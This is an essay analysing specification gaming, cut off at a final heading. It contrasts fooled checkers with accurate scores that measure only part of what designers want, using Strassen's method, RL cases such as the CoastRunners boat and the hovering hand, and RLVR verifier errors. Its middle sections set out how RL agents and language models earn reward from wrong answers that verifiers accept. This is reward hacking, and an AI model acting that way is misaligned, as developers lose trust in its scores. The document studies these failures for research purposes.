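# Does exact optimization of an incomplete objective count as specification gaming?

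## The question and its terms

In AI safety research, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Two different cases can fit this definition. In one, a flaw in the program that scores the results gives bad work a good score. In the other, the score is accurate but measures only part of what people wanted. Published definitions differ on whether the term should cover both cases, and the disagreement is easier to follow with an example small enough to count by hand.

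### A search for cheap multiplication

Suppose a team wants to multiply matrices faster. It writes a search program that proposes procedures for multiplying two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$, and it scores each correct procedure by the number of scalar multiplications, the fewer the better. In the schoolbook method each of the four entries of the product $C$ is a sum of two terms, such as $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$, which makes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with 7 multiplications. As Pan (2018), in *Fast Feasible and Unfeasible Matrix Multiplication*, writes it out, the method first forms four products,

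$$p_1=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}),\quad p_2=(a_{21}+a_{22})b_{11},\quad p_3=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}),\quad p_4=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),$$
followed by three more,

$$p_5=(a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22},\quad p_6=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}),\quad p_7=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})$$

and then assembles the answer:

$$c_{11}=p_1+p_4+p_7-p_5,\quad c_{12}=p_3+p_5,\quad c_{21}=p_2+p_4,\quad c_{22}=p_1+p_3+p_6-p_2.$$

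In $p_3+p_5$, the two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel and leave $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, the correct upper-right entry of the product. Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions, while the schoolbook method uses 4. Shmuel Winograd proved that no method for 2×2 matrices uses fewer than seven multiplications, as *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm for Matrices of Arbitrary Order* (2010) recounts, so a search that returns Strassen's method has reached the best possible score.

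A poor checker might run each procedure on a few pairs of matrices and pass any that comes within 0.01 of the right answer. Removing $p_7$ from Strassen's method leaves six multiplications, one fewer than a correct procedure needs, and makes $c_{11}$ wrong by exactly $(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})$. This error is zero whenever $a_{12}=a_{22}$, as in a matrix of ones, and only 0.009 when $a_{12}=0.52$, $a_{22}=0.51$ and $b_{21}+b_{22}=0.9$. If the error is this small on every test pair, the search reports the incorrect procedure as a record.

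Checkers in use have had holes of both sorts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic graders that supply rewards for training language models. It reports a mathematics grader that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. It also reports that the original tests of MBPP, a set of programming exercises, accept 15.3% of samples that a longer set of tests rejects, although inspection found only about half of those samples to be wrong.

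In the matrix case the remedy is cheap, because correctness is a matter of algebra. Three lists of coefficients describe a procedure of this type completely. For multiplication number $l$, the coefficients $u^{(l)}$ give the share of each entry of $A$ in the left factor, $v^{(l)}$ the share of each entry of $B$ in the right factor, and $w^{(l)}$ the share of the resulting product in each entry of $C$. A procedure with $r$ multiplications is correct precisely when

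$$\sum_{l=1}^{r} u^{(l)}_{i_1 i_2}\, v^{(l)}_{j_1 j_2}\, w^{(l)}_{k_1 k_2} = \delta_{i_2 j_1}\,\delta_{i_1 k_2}\,\delta_{j_2 k_1}$$

for every choice of indices, where $\delta$ is 1 if its two indices agree and 0 otherwise. These are the Brent equations, in the form that *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) gives them. Multiply everything out, and each product of an $A$-entry and a $B$-entry must have coefficient 1 in the entry of $C$ where it belongs and 0 in the others. For 2×2 matrices that makes 64 equations, and a computer can check them for Strassen's method in whole numbers, so no tolerance comes into it. The six-product procedure fails, since $a_{12}b_{21}$ belongs in $c_{11}$ with coefficient 1 and, without $p_7$, has coefficient 0. Strassen's method passes all 64.

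The search with the algebraic checker returns Strassen's method, correctly scored at 7 multiplications. The team uses it on small matrices and may well find it slower than the schoolbook method. Pan explains that people once counted multiplications because in the 1960s a floating-point multiplication usually took two or three times as long as an addition. The two now take about the same time, so the total number of operations matters, and Strassen's method uses 25 where the schoolbook method uses 12. Even in the 1960s, Strassen's method would have been slower when the matrix entries were single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but adds fourteen additions. It is faster only where a multiplication takes longer than fourteen additions.

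For large matrices that condition holds. Strassen's formulas still work when the entries are themselves matrices, and multiplying two $s \times s$ blocks the schoolbook way takes $2s^3-s^2$ operations, against $s^2$ for adding them. The ratio is $2s-1$, which passes 14 at $s=8$, so on a bare count of operations a single application of the formulas wins from 16×16 upward. (Applied again and again down to single numbers, the formulas save operations only from $n=1024$, according to *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm for Matrices of Arbitrary Order*.)

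In measured times, the crossover comes at much larger matrices. Dayton and Baker (2026), in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, timed a one-level version against the standard library routine on an Apple M2 processor and found it faster only from about $n=500$. Huang, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS*, give 2000 as a usual switch point for earlier implementations and lowered it to 500. They attribute the late crossover more to the extra movement of data through memory than to the additions. Counting additions as well would therefore have only partly helped the team. The score also omits memory use as well as speed. Dayton and Baker's three-level variant runs large multiplications in 80% of the standard routine's time but uses 2.25 times the memory.

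### The levels of an objective

The false record and the slow method go wrong at different points between what the team wanted and what it got. DeepMind's safety team proposed terms for these points in 2018. The *ideal specification* is a perfect description of the designers' wishes, the *design specification* is the objective they actually give the system, and the *revealed specification* is the objective an observer would recover from the system's behaviour. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of designers who want a robot to carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. They might write a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and wrong placement. The robot's behaviour then shows how good the formula was.

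In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar added the *model specification*, the best objective anyone could write in the chosen formalism, above the design specification, and the *implementation specification*, the code that runs, below it. For the matrix search, the five levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | In the matrix search |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Correct products, fast on the team's own machines and matrix sizes, with tolerable memory use and rounding error |
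| Model | The best score that a formula can compute from a procedure's coefficients, perhaps a weighted count of multiplications and additions |
| Design (the stated objective) | A correct procedure with as few multiplications as possible |
| Implementation | The checker program, with its test inputs and tolerance or its 64 equations |
| Revealed | The objective that the winning procedures suggest |

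The problem with the six-product procedure arises between design and implementation, because the team asked for correct products and the program tested for something weaker. The slowness of Strassen's method arises at a higher level, between ideal and design. Some of it arises above even the model level, since a procedure's coefficients do not determine how long a particular chip will spend moving data. An observer who saw only the winning procedures would infer "few multiplications, small errors on the test inputs" from the first run and "few multiplications, no errors" from the second, and nothing about speed from either.

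Work on training language models often uses only two levels. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends, usually for a correct final answer, and $\tilde r$ for the reward the verifier emits. They point out that defining $r^*$ already involves a choice. Rewarding a correct answer reached through bad reasoning is a false positive if the designer also intends valid reasoning, but not if the designer intends only a correct final answer. Comparing only $r^*$ and $\tilde r$ does not distinguish a flaw in the checker from a gap in the written objective.

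### What an exact check promises

An *optimizer* is any process that generates candidates and favours those with the better recorded score. Examples include the matrix search and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more frequent. Optimizers respond to the score as the code computes it, including any bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ran a template search and a small reinforcement-learning loop against deliberately faulty verifiers, and both received high rewards for mostly incorrect work.

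A *proxy* is a measure that people optimize in place of the ideal objective. The team, for example, used the multiplication count in place of speed. Rudner and Toner consider proxies normal in machine learning, because its methods typically force designers to write down a simplified version of what they want.

A *checker*, or verifier, is the program or procedure that decides whether, or how well, a candidate meets the stated objective. An *exact check* never credits a candidate with more of the stated objective than it has, though it may credit it with less. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based grader that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, marked 10.4% of correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct, so it counts as exact on that sample. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use a related but looser term, calling a verifier optimistic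 if its scores exceed the true reward on average over a set of probe texts. Because this is an average, a verifier that is not optimistic can still give particular candidates too much credit, and an optimizer may find them.

Whether a check is exact depends on the objective as well as the program. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) mentions a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic modulo 2. A check carried out modulo 2 is exact if the objective is a method for that arithmetic, but it is unsound if the method must work for ordinary numbers, because it would accept this one.

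A less clear-cut instance comes from Arunkumar and colleagues, who trained a language model to explain the decisions of access-control policies by naming the features of a request that determined the outcome. A program can check exactly whether the named features are sufficient to determine the decision. But the researchers cared about faithfulness, which also penalizes naming irrelevant features, so the program's score overestimates it. During training, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three determined the decision. The sufficiency score reached 0.940 out of 1, while faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

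Exactness, then, guarantees that the score is correct, but not that it measures everything people wanted. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the limiting case. A software verifier proves that a program agrees with its written specification, but a specification may consist of the single clause "ensures true", which every output satisfies, so the proof is sound but worthless. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by machine. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement encodes the intended problem. Lists of necessary constraints have the same limit. Failing one is reliable evidence against a solution, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes, but passing them all does not certify the whole solution.

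The Brent equations also do not account for the number of additions. Winograd found a variant of Strassen's method that uses 15 additions instead of 18. Both methods score 7, so chance determines which one the search returns.

### The two questions

The six-product procedure fails its stated objective, which called for correct products. One line of algebra shows this, without asking what the team wanted. Strassen's method meets every written condition and reaches a proven minimum, but it still disappoints the team. The question is whether this is the same kind of failure as a false result that gets past a faulty checker. The answer may depend on distinguishing three cases: a fooled checker, a measure that mattered only as a sign of something now absent (substitution), and a measure that matters in itself but leaves out other things that matter too (omission).

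The other question is what standard makes the result a failure if no checker was fooled. It cannot be the stated objective, because the result fully satisfies it. That leaves the designers' wishes, which are mostly unwritten and differ from one designer to the next. Pan treats faster multiplication of realistic matrices and faster multiplication of unboundedly large ones as two distinct challenges, which have been pursued separately since 1980. A theorist who works on the unbounded case wants the number 7, because applying the formulas repeatedly makes the work grow as $n^{\log_2 7}$, about $n^{2.81}$, instead of the schoolbook method's $n^3$. The same output would please that theorist and annoy an engineer who has many small matrices to multiply. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for surprising solutions in general. They write that welcome and unwelcome solutions lie on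 a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

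## Telling a fooled checker from an incomplete objective

We can identify a fooled checker without deciding which solutions are welcome, by rescoring the optimizer's result with a perfect checker of the stated objective. If the score falls, the original checker gave undeserved credit and was fooled. For example, the six-product procedure from the matrix search goes from a record to a failure when it is rescored this way.

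If the score stands, the next question is whether the designers wanted the measured quantity for itself. One way to tell is to imagine a result with the same high score but none of the things the designers hoped would come with it. The case is substitution if they would have no use for that result, and omission if it would still give them something they wanted but lack something else.

Strassen's method still scores 7 when rescored. An engineer with many small matrices gains no speed from the low multiplication count and so has no use for it, which makes the case substitution. With large matrices the method is faster, and if the engineer objects to the extra memory it uses, the case is omission. The question about purpose can therefore have different answers for different users, even though the rescored result is the same for all of them.

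### Four well-known cases

OpenAI, working with DeepMind's safety team, trained simulated robots on human judgements instead of a written reward. An evaluator watched two short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot against that function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The checker was a person judging depth from a flat image. A perfect checker with access to the object's position would find the hand empty and would lower the score, so this is a case of a fooled checker.

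In the Lego case, from the same year, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for earlier stages, giving 0.125 when the fingers were close to the first brick and 0.25 for a grasp, compared with 1 for the stack. The program registered a grasp when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers took to be possible only if the arm was holding it. In one failed version, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward without grasping anything.

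Krakovna and colleagues retell the case with the height of the brick's bottom face as the stated objective. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, so the score is accurate. But the height mattered only as a sign that the brick had been lifted, and it had not been, so in this version the flip is a substitution.

The boat is a clearer case of substitution. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20%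 more than human players. The program earned every point under the game's rules, so rescoring would change nothing, but the researchers had wanted points only as a sign of good racing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a thought experiment in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water because that is the quickest route. The robot puts the box where the designers wanted it, but they also wanted the vase intact, and the reward left that out. This is omission. According to the paper, such an objective implicitly expresses indifference to everything it does not mention. The paper also imagines a cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, that switches off its own vision so that it finds none. This is a case of a fooled checker, because a perfect checker would still see the dirt.

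Krakovna and colleagues, in a 2020 post for DeepMind, present both the brick and the boat as specification gaming. The boat's score was correct, and so was the brick's, as they describe the reward. If both cases count, specification gaming does not require a fooled checker, and a correct score does not excuse a disappointing result. One could still distinguish substitution from omission. The circling boat gave its designers nothing they wanted, whereas the robot with the box did half of what its designers had in mind. Published definitions differ on whether the vase case belongs with the boat.

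### Wrong answers that a verifier accepts

When language models are trained, the checker is often a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. An earlier method trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a fixed function $v(x,y)$, which checks response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training maximizes the average of $v$ minus a penalty for drifting from the language model's original behaviour. Typical checks are unit tests for code and exact matches with a known answer in mathematics, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

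According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the key advantage of RLVR is that it has no learned reward model, and its "only failure mode" is a response that passes verification without being correct, for example by exploiting weak test cases. That description covers a fooled checker but leaves out a correct answer that lacks something else people wanted, because in that case the verifier makes no error.

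Within its limits the failure is serious, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training makes it worse. They hold a pass/fail verifier fixed and assume that it accepts every correct response, along with some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's response passes, and $q$ the share of passing responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then $p_G = p(1-q)$, and its rate of change during training is

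$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the correctness gained as more responses pass, and the second is the correctness lost as a larger share of the passing responses become wrong. The reward is $p$ alone, so it can rise while correctness falls, which happens whenever $p\,\dot q$ exceeds $(1-q)\,\dot p$.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters link its responses. The simplest example in the paper has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one, a wrong one that passes, and one that fails. Each has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. If $p_H$ is the probability of the wrong response that passes, training changes the log of the ratio $p_H/p_G$ at the rate

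$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

The two passing responses earn the same reward, but the model produces the more probable one more often, so training reinforces it more often. That response then becomes even more probable relative to the other.

In larger models the responses share parameters, and a second influence enters. Write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. The wrong share grows exactly when

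$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the second term *hack bias*, which is never negative and, for given directions, increases with the share of accepted errors. They call the first term *leakage*. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses, and if it is negative enough, it can reverse the growth. In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the threshold is one half, as in the simpler formula.

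They tested this in a small simulated problem with known correct answers, in which two thirds of the initial responses passed. The table shows the two terms at the start of training, calculated from the paper's formulas, and how correctness changed as the pass rate rose.

| Initial share of wrong answers among those accepted | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
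| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | 1.2 | +1 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | Rose |

The last two rows differ from the second only in the features of the rejected responses, which receive no reward in any of the runs. So a faulty verifier does not always cause the decline, and we can't predict a decline just from how many errors the verifier accepts. The condition also describes the model only at one moment, and its terms change during training.

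Once the model has shifted towards accepted errors, the reward does not push it back. A correct response and an accepted error each earn 1, so moving probability from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. In the three-response example, the factor $1-p$ also shrinks towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%, and training stalls with whatever mixture the model has reached.

More data from the same verifier would not help either. Suppose that every accepted response is correct in one run and half are wrong in a second run, with the same verifier, starting model and random choices in both. The two runs produce identical logs, so no monitor that reads only the logs can tell them apart. Moya and colleagues prove from this that no adjustment based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model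 cannot guarantee this either. It caps the change in the probability of accepted errors at $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the drift measured as a KL divergence, so a drift of 0.02 lets that probability rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. These results are about guarantees, but someone who knows more about the task than the verifier does may still recognize the errors.

In the paper's language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table and write out the resulting twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained an error, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of training, the pass rate on test prompts had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of fully correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All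 five repetitions showed the same pattern. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included copied hints, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

Rescoring settles the classification, since a perfect checker of the twelve digits reduces the pass rate from 99.4% to 2.2%. This case is easy because the prompt requires the whole answer and the verifier checks only part of it, so the stated objective is not in doubt.

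### When the tests might be the objective

When the checker is a test suite, it is often unclear whether the checker was fooled or the objective was incomplete. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that recognizes leap years, and the tests try 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all four tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. If the stated objective was a correct leap-year function, a perfect checker would reject the program, so the tests were a fooled checker. If the stated objective was to pass these four tests, the program met it and its score is accurate. Under the question about purpose, this second case is then substitution, because nobody wants four passed tests for their own sake.

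Moya and colleagues take the first reading. They define an accepted error relative to the intended task, and give the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. They also cite experiments in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but learned to list each example's label instead. The verifier checked only those labels, so the score is false if the task was to find the rule, though it would be true if the task were only to label these examples correctly.

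The same ambiguity affects two of the well-known cases.

| Case | Wider stated objective: fooled checker | Narrower stated objective: substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering hand | Grasp the object | Win the evaluator's approval |
| Lego brick | Raise the brick 3 cm above the table | Raise its bottom face 3 cm above the table |
| Leap-year program | Recognize leap years | Pass these four tests |

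Published accounts of the Lego brick support both readings. Popov and colleagues list the rewarded condition as a brick at least 3 cm above the table, and they attribute the flip to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. On that account, the checker was faulty. Krakovna and colleagues treat the height of the bottom face as what the designers asked for, which makes the objective incomplete. In both accounts, the arm flipped the brick without stacking it.

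The distinction between fooled checkers and true scores is therefore only as clear as the stated objective, so anyone applying the test has to establish that objective before rescoring. The evidence has to come from what the designers wrote for the system, which means the prompt, the task description or, failing both, the reward code. The program's behaviour can't settle it. If a prompt asks for a leap-year function and hidden tests check the result, the stated objective is to write the function, but if a developer supplies the four tests and asks the program to make them pass, the stated objective is to pass them. The boat's designers gave the program only the game score as a statement of the task, so calling the score false would mean judging it against a goal they never stated.

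The wider reading preserves the distinction if the stated objective includes only what the designers wrote down. If it included everything they wanted, every disappointment would be a checker error. The box-moving robot would have fooled its checker, since the checker missed the vase, and so would any program that works but that a project's maintainers would reject. Keeping to what was written down still gives some odd results. Two teams could get the same faulty leap-year program from the same four tests, and one would have a fooled checker and the other a substitution, because their prompts differed by one sentence.

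The oddity matters less than it might seem, because both teams end up with a useless program. In the vase case, by contrast, the box has moved and someone wanted it moved, however the task is worded. The boundary around omission therefore depends on what the result is worth to the designers, and rewording the checker's job cannot make moving the box worthless.

Rescoring is also difficult in practice because perfect checkers are rare outside algebra. Stricter tests can reject correct work, as the longer MBPP tests did, so a lower score on them is not by itself proof of a fooled checker. Even in the digit experiment, the prompt calls for each replacement and then the final answer, but the researchers' label for correctness depends only on the final answer.

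### Three repairs

When a checker has been fooled, the fix is to improve the checker. For the hovering hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, and left the goal unchanged. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses for full correctness and used the results to push training away from errors the verifier had accepted. Correctness on test prompts was 2.2% without audits, 97.2% when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were (about 72 per run instead of 293). The audits worked because they added information about correctness that the verifier did not have.

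No improvement of this kind would have helped with the boat, because the targets were already counted accurately. Substitution requires a different measure. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, since most people who play the game try to complete the course, asking people to rate whole episodes, or carrying over a reward function learned from many similar games. It warned that the last could also go wrong, because a program that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as equally minor where the stakes are higher.

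Krakovna and colleagues note that rewards for intermediate progress, called *shaping rewards*, can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based scheme, the designer assigns each state a number $\Phi$, such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for a step is the change $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$. These changes add up to zero around a closed loop, so a boat earns no net reward by circling in a lagoon.

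For the Lego task, Popov and colleagues also found a way to remove the intermediate rewards. They started training episodes at random points along successful attempts by an arm that could already do the task, so a finished stack was often only a few movements away. The arm had previously learned nothing from a reward for the stack alone, but with these starting points it learned to stack reliably in every run within a million simulated steps. This method requires a trained arm or a human operator to demonstrate the task first.

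When an objective leaves something out, the designers need to add to the existing measure rather than replace it. If they think of the vase in advance, they can add a penalty for knocking it over. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a room contains many kinds of "vase", such as electrical sockets that the robot could short-circuit and walls that it could damage, and listing them all may not be feasible. As an alternative, they discuss a general penalty for changing the environment. The crudest version penalizes any difference between the room's present and initial states, which would also lead the robot to resist changes that other people make. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway across the room with a heavy box. They also consider penalizing the robot's capacity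 to influence its surroundings, but a naive version would give it a reason to destroy the vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later.

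## What selecting on a partial measure misses: the regressional effect

Designers who cannot list everything they want still have to choose among candidates by what they can measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and *Goodhart's law* now refers to many ways in which a measure fails once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types that Garrabrant had proposed earlier, and treats the *regressional* effect as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. Anyone who selects for a high proxy selects for the goal and also for the difference between the proxy and the goal. That difference can come from something in the proxy that is not part of the goal, or from a part of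 the goal that the proxy omits, and these two cases have different consequences.

### When the score contains luck

Suppose the matrix team times each procedure instead of counting multiplications, while other programs on the same machine disturb the timings. Let $V$ be how much faster a procedure really is than the average candidate, and $U$ the advantage that the clock records. In the simplest model,

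$$U = V + N,$$

where $N$ is noise that is independent of $V$. If $V$ and $N$ both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), each accounts for half of the variation in $U$, and the expected true advantage of a candidate with recorded score $u$ is

$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

With other variances the factor is $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2)$ instead of one half.

Among 1,000 candidates, the highest recorded score averages about 4.58. Half of that is luck, so the winner's true advantage averages only 2.29. This is less than the 3.24 average for the candidate that is really fastest, but still far more than the average of 0 from picking at random.

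The winner would usually score lower if it were timed again. Under the rescoring test, the clock therefore counts as a fooled checker, even though the winning procedure was only lucky.

The same equation can describe substitution. $N$ is then the part of an accurate count that has no value to the designers, such as the points a boat can earn without racing. $N$ may not be independent of $V$ in this case, but the score still overstates what the designers care about.

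### When the score leaves something out

The closest case to omission that Manheim and Garrabrant describe is "ignored additional cause", in which the goal depends on several factors and the metric relates to only some of them. If the missing factor varies as ordinary error would, they class the result as a worsened regressional effect. They do not calculate the value of the selected option, so the short calculation that follows is not theirs.

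Let $V = X + Y$, where the designers value both parts, and let $U = X$, measured without error. $X$ might be speed and $Y$ economy of memory, each compared with the average candidate. If $Y$ is independent of $X$ and has mean zero, then

$$E[V \mid U=u] = u + E[Y \mid X=u] = u.$$

There is no overestimate. The score is accurate as a measure of $X$, and it is also the best available forecast of $V$.

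With standard normal $X$ and $Y$ and 1,000 candidates, the highest $X$ averages about 3.24. That candidate's $Y$ averages zero, so its expected $V$ is also 3.24. The highest $V$ in the batch averages 4.58, with $X$ and $Y$ averaging 2.29 each. About eleven of the thousand candidates have an $X$ above 2.29, so a search that picks the highest $X$ usually misses the candidate with the highest $V$.

The averages for smaller searches follow the same pattern.

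| Candidates | Noisy score: recorded | Noisy score: true $V$ of winner | Noisy score: best $V$ available | Omission: recorded | Omission: true $V$ of winner | Omission: best $V$ available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 4.58 |

In every row, for both models, the winner achieves about 71% of the best available $V$. This share equals the correlation between $U$ and $V$, which is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in both models. The missed opportunity therefore depends only on how closely the measure tracks the goal, and can be as large with a perfect instrument as with a noisy one. The overestimate occurs only when the score includes something that is not in the goal.

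So the regressional effect covers omission only in the weak sense that the candidate with the highest proxy score is often not the one with the highest goal value. The strong sense would require the winner's true value to fall predictably short of its score, which does not happen here. Manheim and Garrabrant's other name for the effect, "tails come apart", suits the weak sense well. In a batch of 1,000, the winner on $X$ would typically need a $Y$ of about 1.34 to match the best $V$, and only about 9% of candidates have a $Y$ that high.

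### Correlation and weight

Independence is a strong assumption. Choosing between Winograd's and Strassen's methods by multiplication count comes close to meeting it, since the two tie on multiplications and chance decides the number of additions. Speed and memory do not meet it, since the three-level variant that Dayton and Baker timed was faster partly because it used more memory.

To allow for this, let $V = X + wY$, where $w$ is the importance of the omitted part and $\rho$ is its correlation with $X$. Keep both parts standard normal. A candidate with $X=x$ then has an expected $Y$ of $\rho x$, so

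$$E[V \mid X=x] = (1+w\rho)\,x.$$

With $w=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, selecting for a high $X$ also tends to raise $Y$, and the winner among 1,000 has an expected $V$ of 4.86. With $\rho=-0.5$, the winner's $X$ still averages 3.24, but its $Y$ averages −1.62. That leaves an expected $V$ of 1.62, which is still better than a random pick. Anyone who reads the score as a forecast of $V$ now overestimates it by a factor of two, as with the noisy clock. The conclusion that omission causes no overestimate thus depends on the assumption that the omitted part is unrelated to the measured one.

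Selecting on $X$ raises expected $V$ as long as $1+w\rho$ is positive. If $w=3$ and $\rho=-0.5$, this factor is −0.5, and the candidate with the highest $X$ among 1,000 has an expected $V$ of −1.62. Even choosing the higher $X$ of two candidates lowers expected $V$ by about 0.28. The factor has the same sign as the correlation between $X$ and $V$, so the proxy was bad from the start, and a modest sample of candidates with known $V$ could have revealed this. In this model, searching more candidates makes the expected change in $V$ larger but can't reverse its sign. A reversal requires the relationship between $X$ and $V$ to change at high scores, for instance because the two parts compete for a limited resource.

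### Precision and congruity

Economists who study performance pay have long treated noise and omission as separate defects. In their models, a *principal*, such as an employer, cannot verify the value of an *agent*'s work, so it ties pay to a measure of that work. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) found that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally gives imperfect incentives "even when the agent is risk neutral" (indifferent to uncertainty in pay). Feltham and Xie (1994) analysed agents with several tasks. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk.

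Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, puts the two defects into one formula. The agent spends effort $a_i$ on task $i$, at a total cost of $\tfrac12\sum a_i^2$. The work is worth $\sum d_i a_i$ to the principal, while the measure records $\sum y_i a_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Under the best linear pay scheme, the surplus (value minus the costs of effort and of bearing risk) equals the ideal surplus multiplied by

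$$\underbrace{\frac{(d\cdot y)^2}{(d\cdot d)(y\cdot y)}}_{\text{congruity}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2/(y\cdot y)}}_{\text{precision}},$$

where $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk. Congruity is the squared cosine of the angle between what the principal values and what the measure rewards.

For two equally valuable tasks, $d=(1,1)$. A noiseless measure of the first task alone has $y=(1,0)$, which gives a precision of 1 and a congruity of ½. The ideal is one unit of effort on each task, for a surplus of 1, but the agent puts one unit into the first task and none into the second, for a surplus of ½. A noisy measure that covers both tasks, with $r\sigma^2=2$, has a congruity of 1 and a precision of ½, so the principal loses the same amount. Better instruments would reduce the loss only for the noisy measure.

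The precision factor does not carry over directly to a search program. It arises because a cautious employee wants compensation for uncertain pay, whereas noise harms a search by letting some candidates win by luck. Congruity carries over better, though Budde shows that it also depends on how the tasks affect each other's costs. In his example, effort on one task lowers the other's cost, and congruity rises from ½ to ¾. With two equally valuable tasks and a measure of the first alone, as above, his formula gives the same ¾ for this interaction. It gives only ¼ if effort on one task raises the other's cost to the same degree. The interaction between costs plays much the same part as the correlation $\rho$ does in selection.

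### What more measurement can repair

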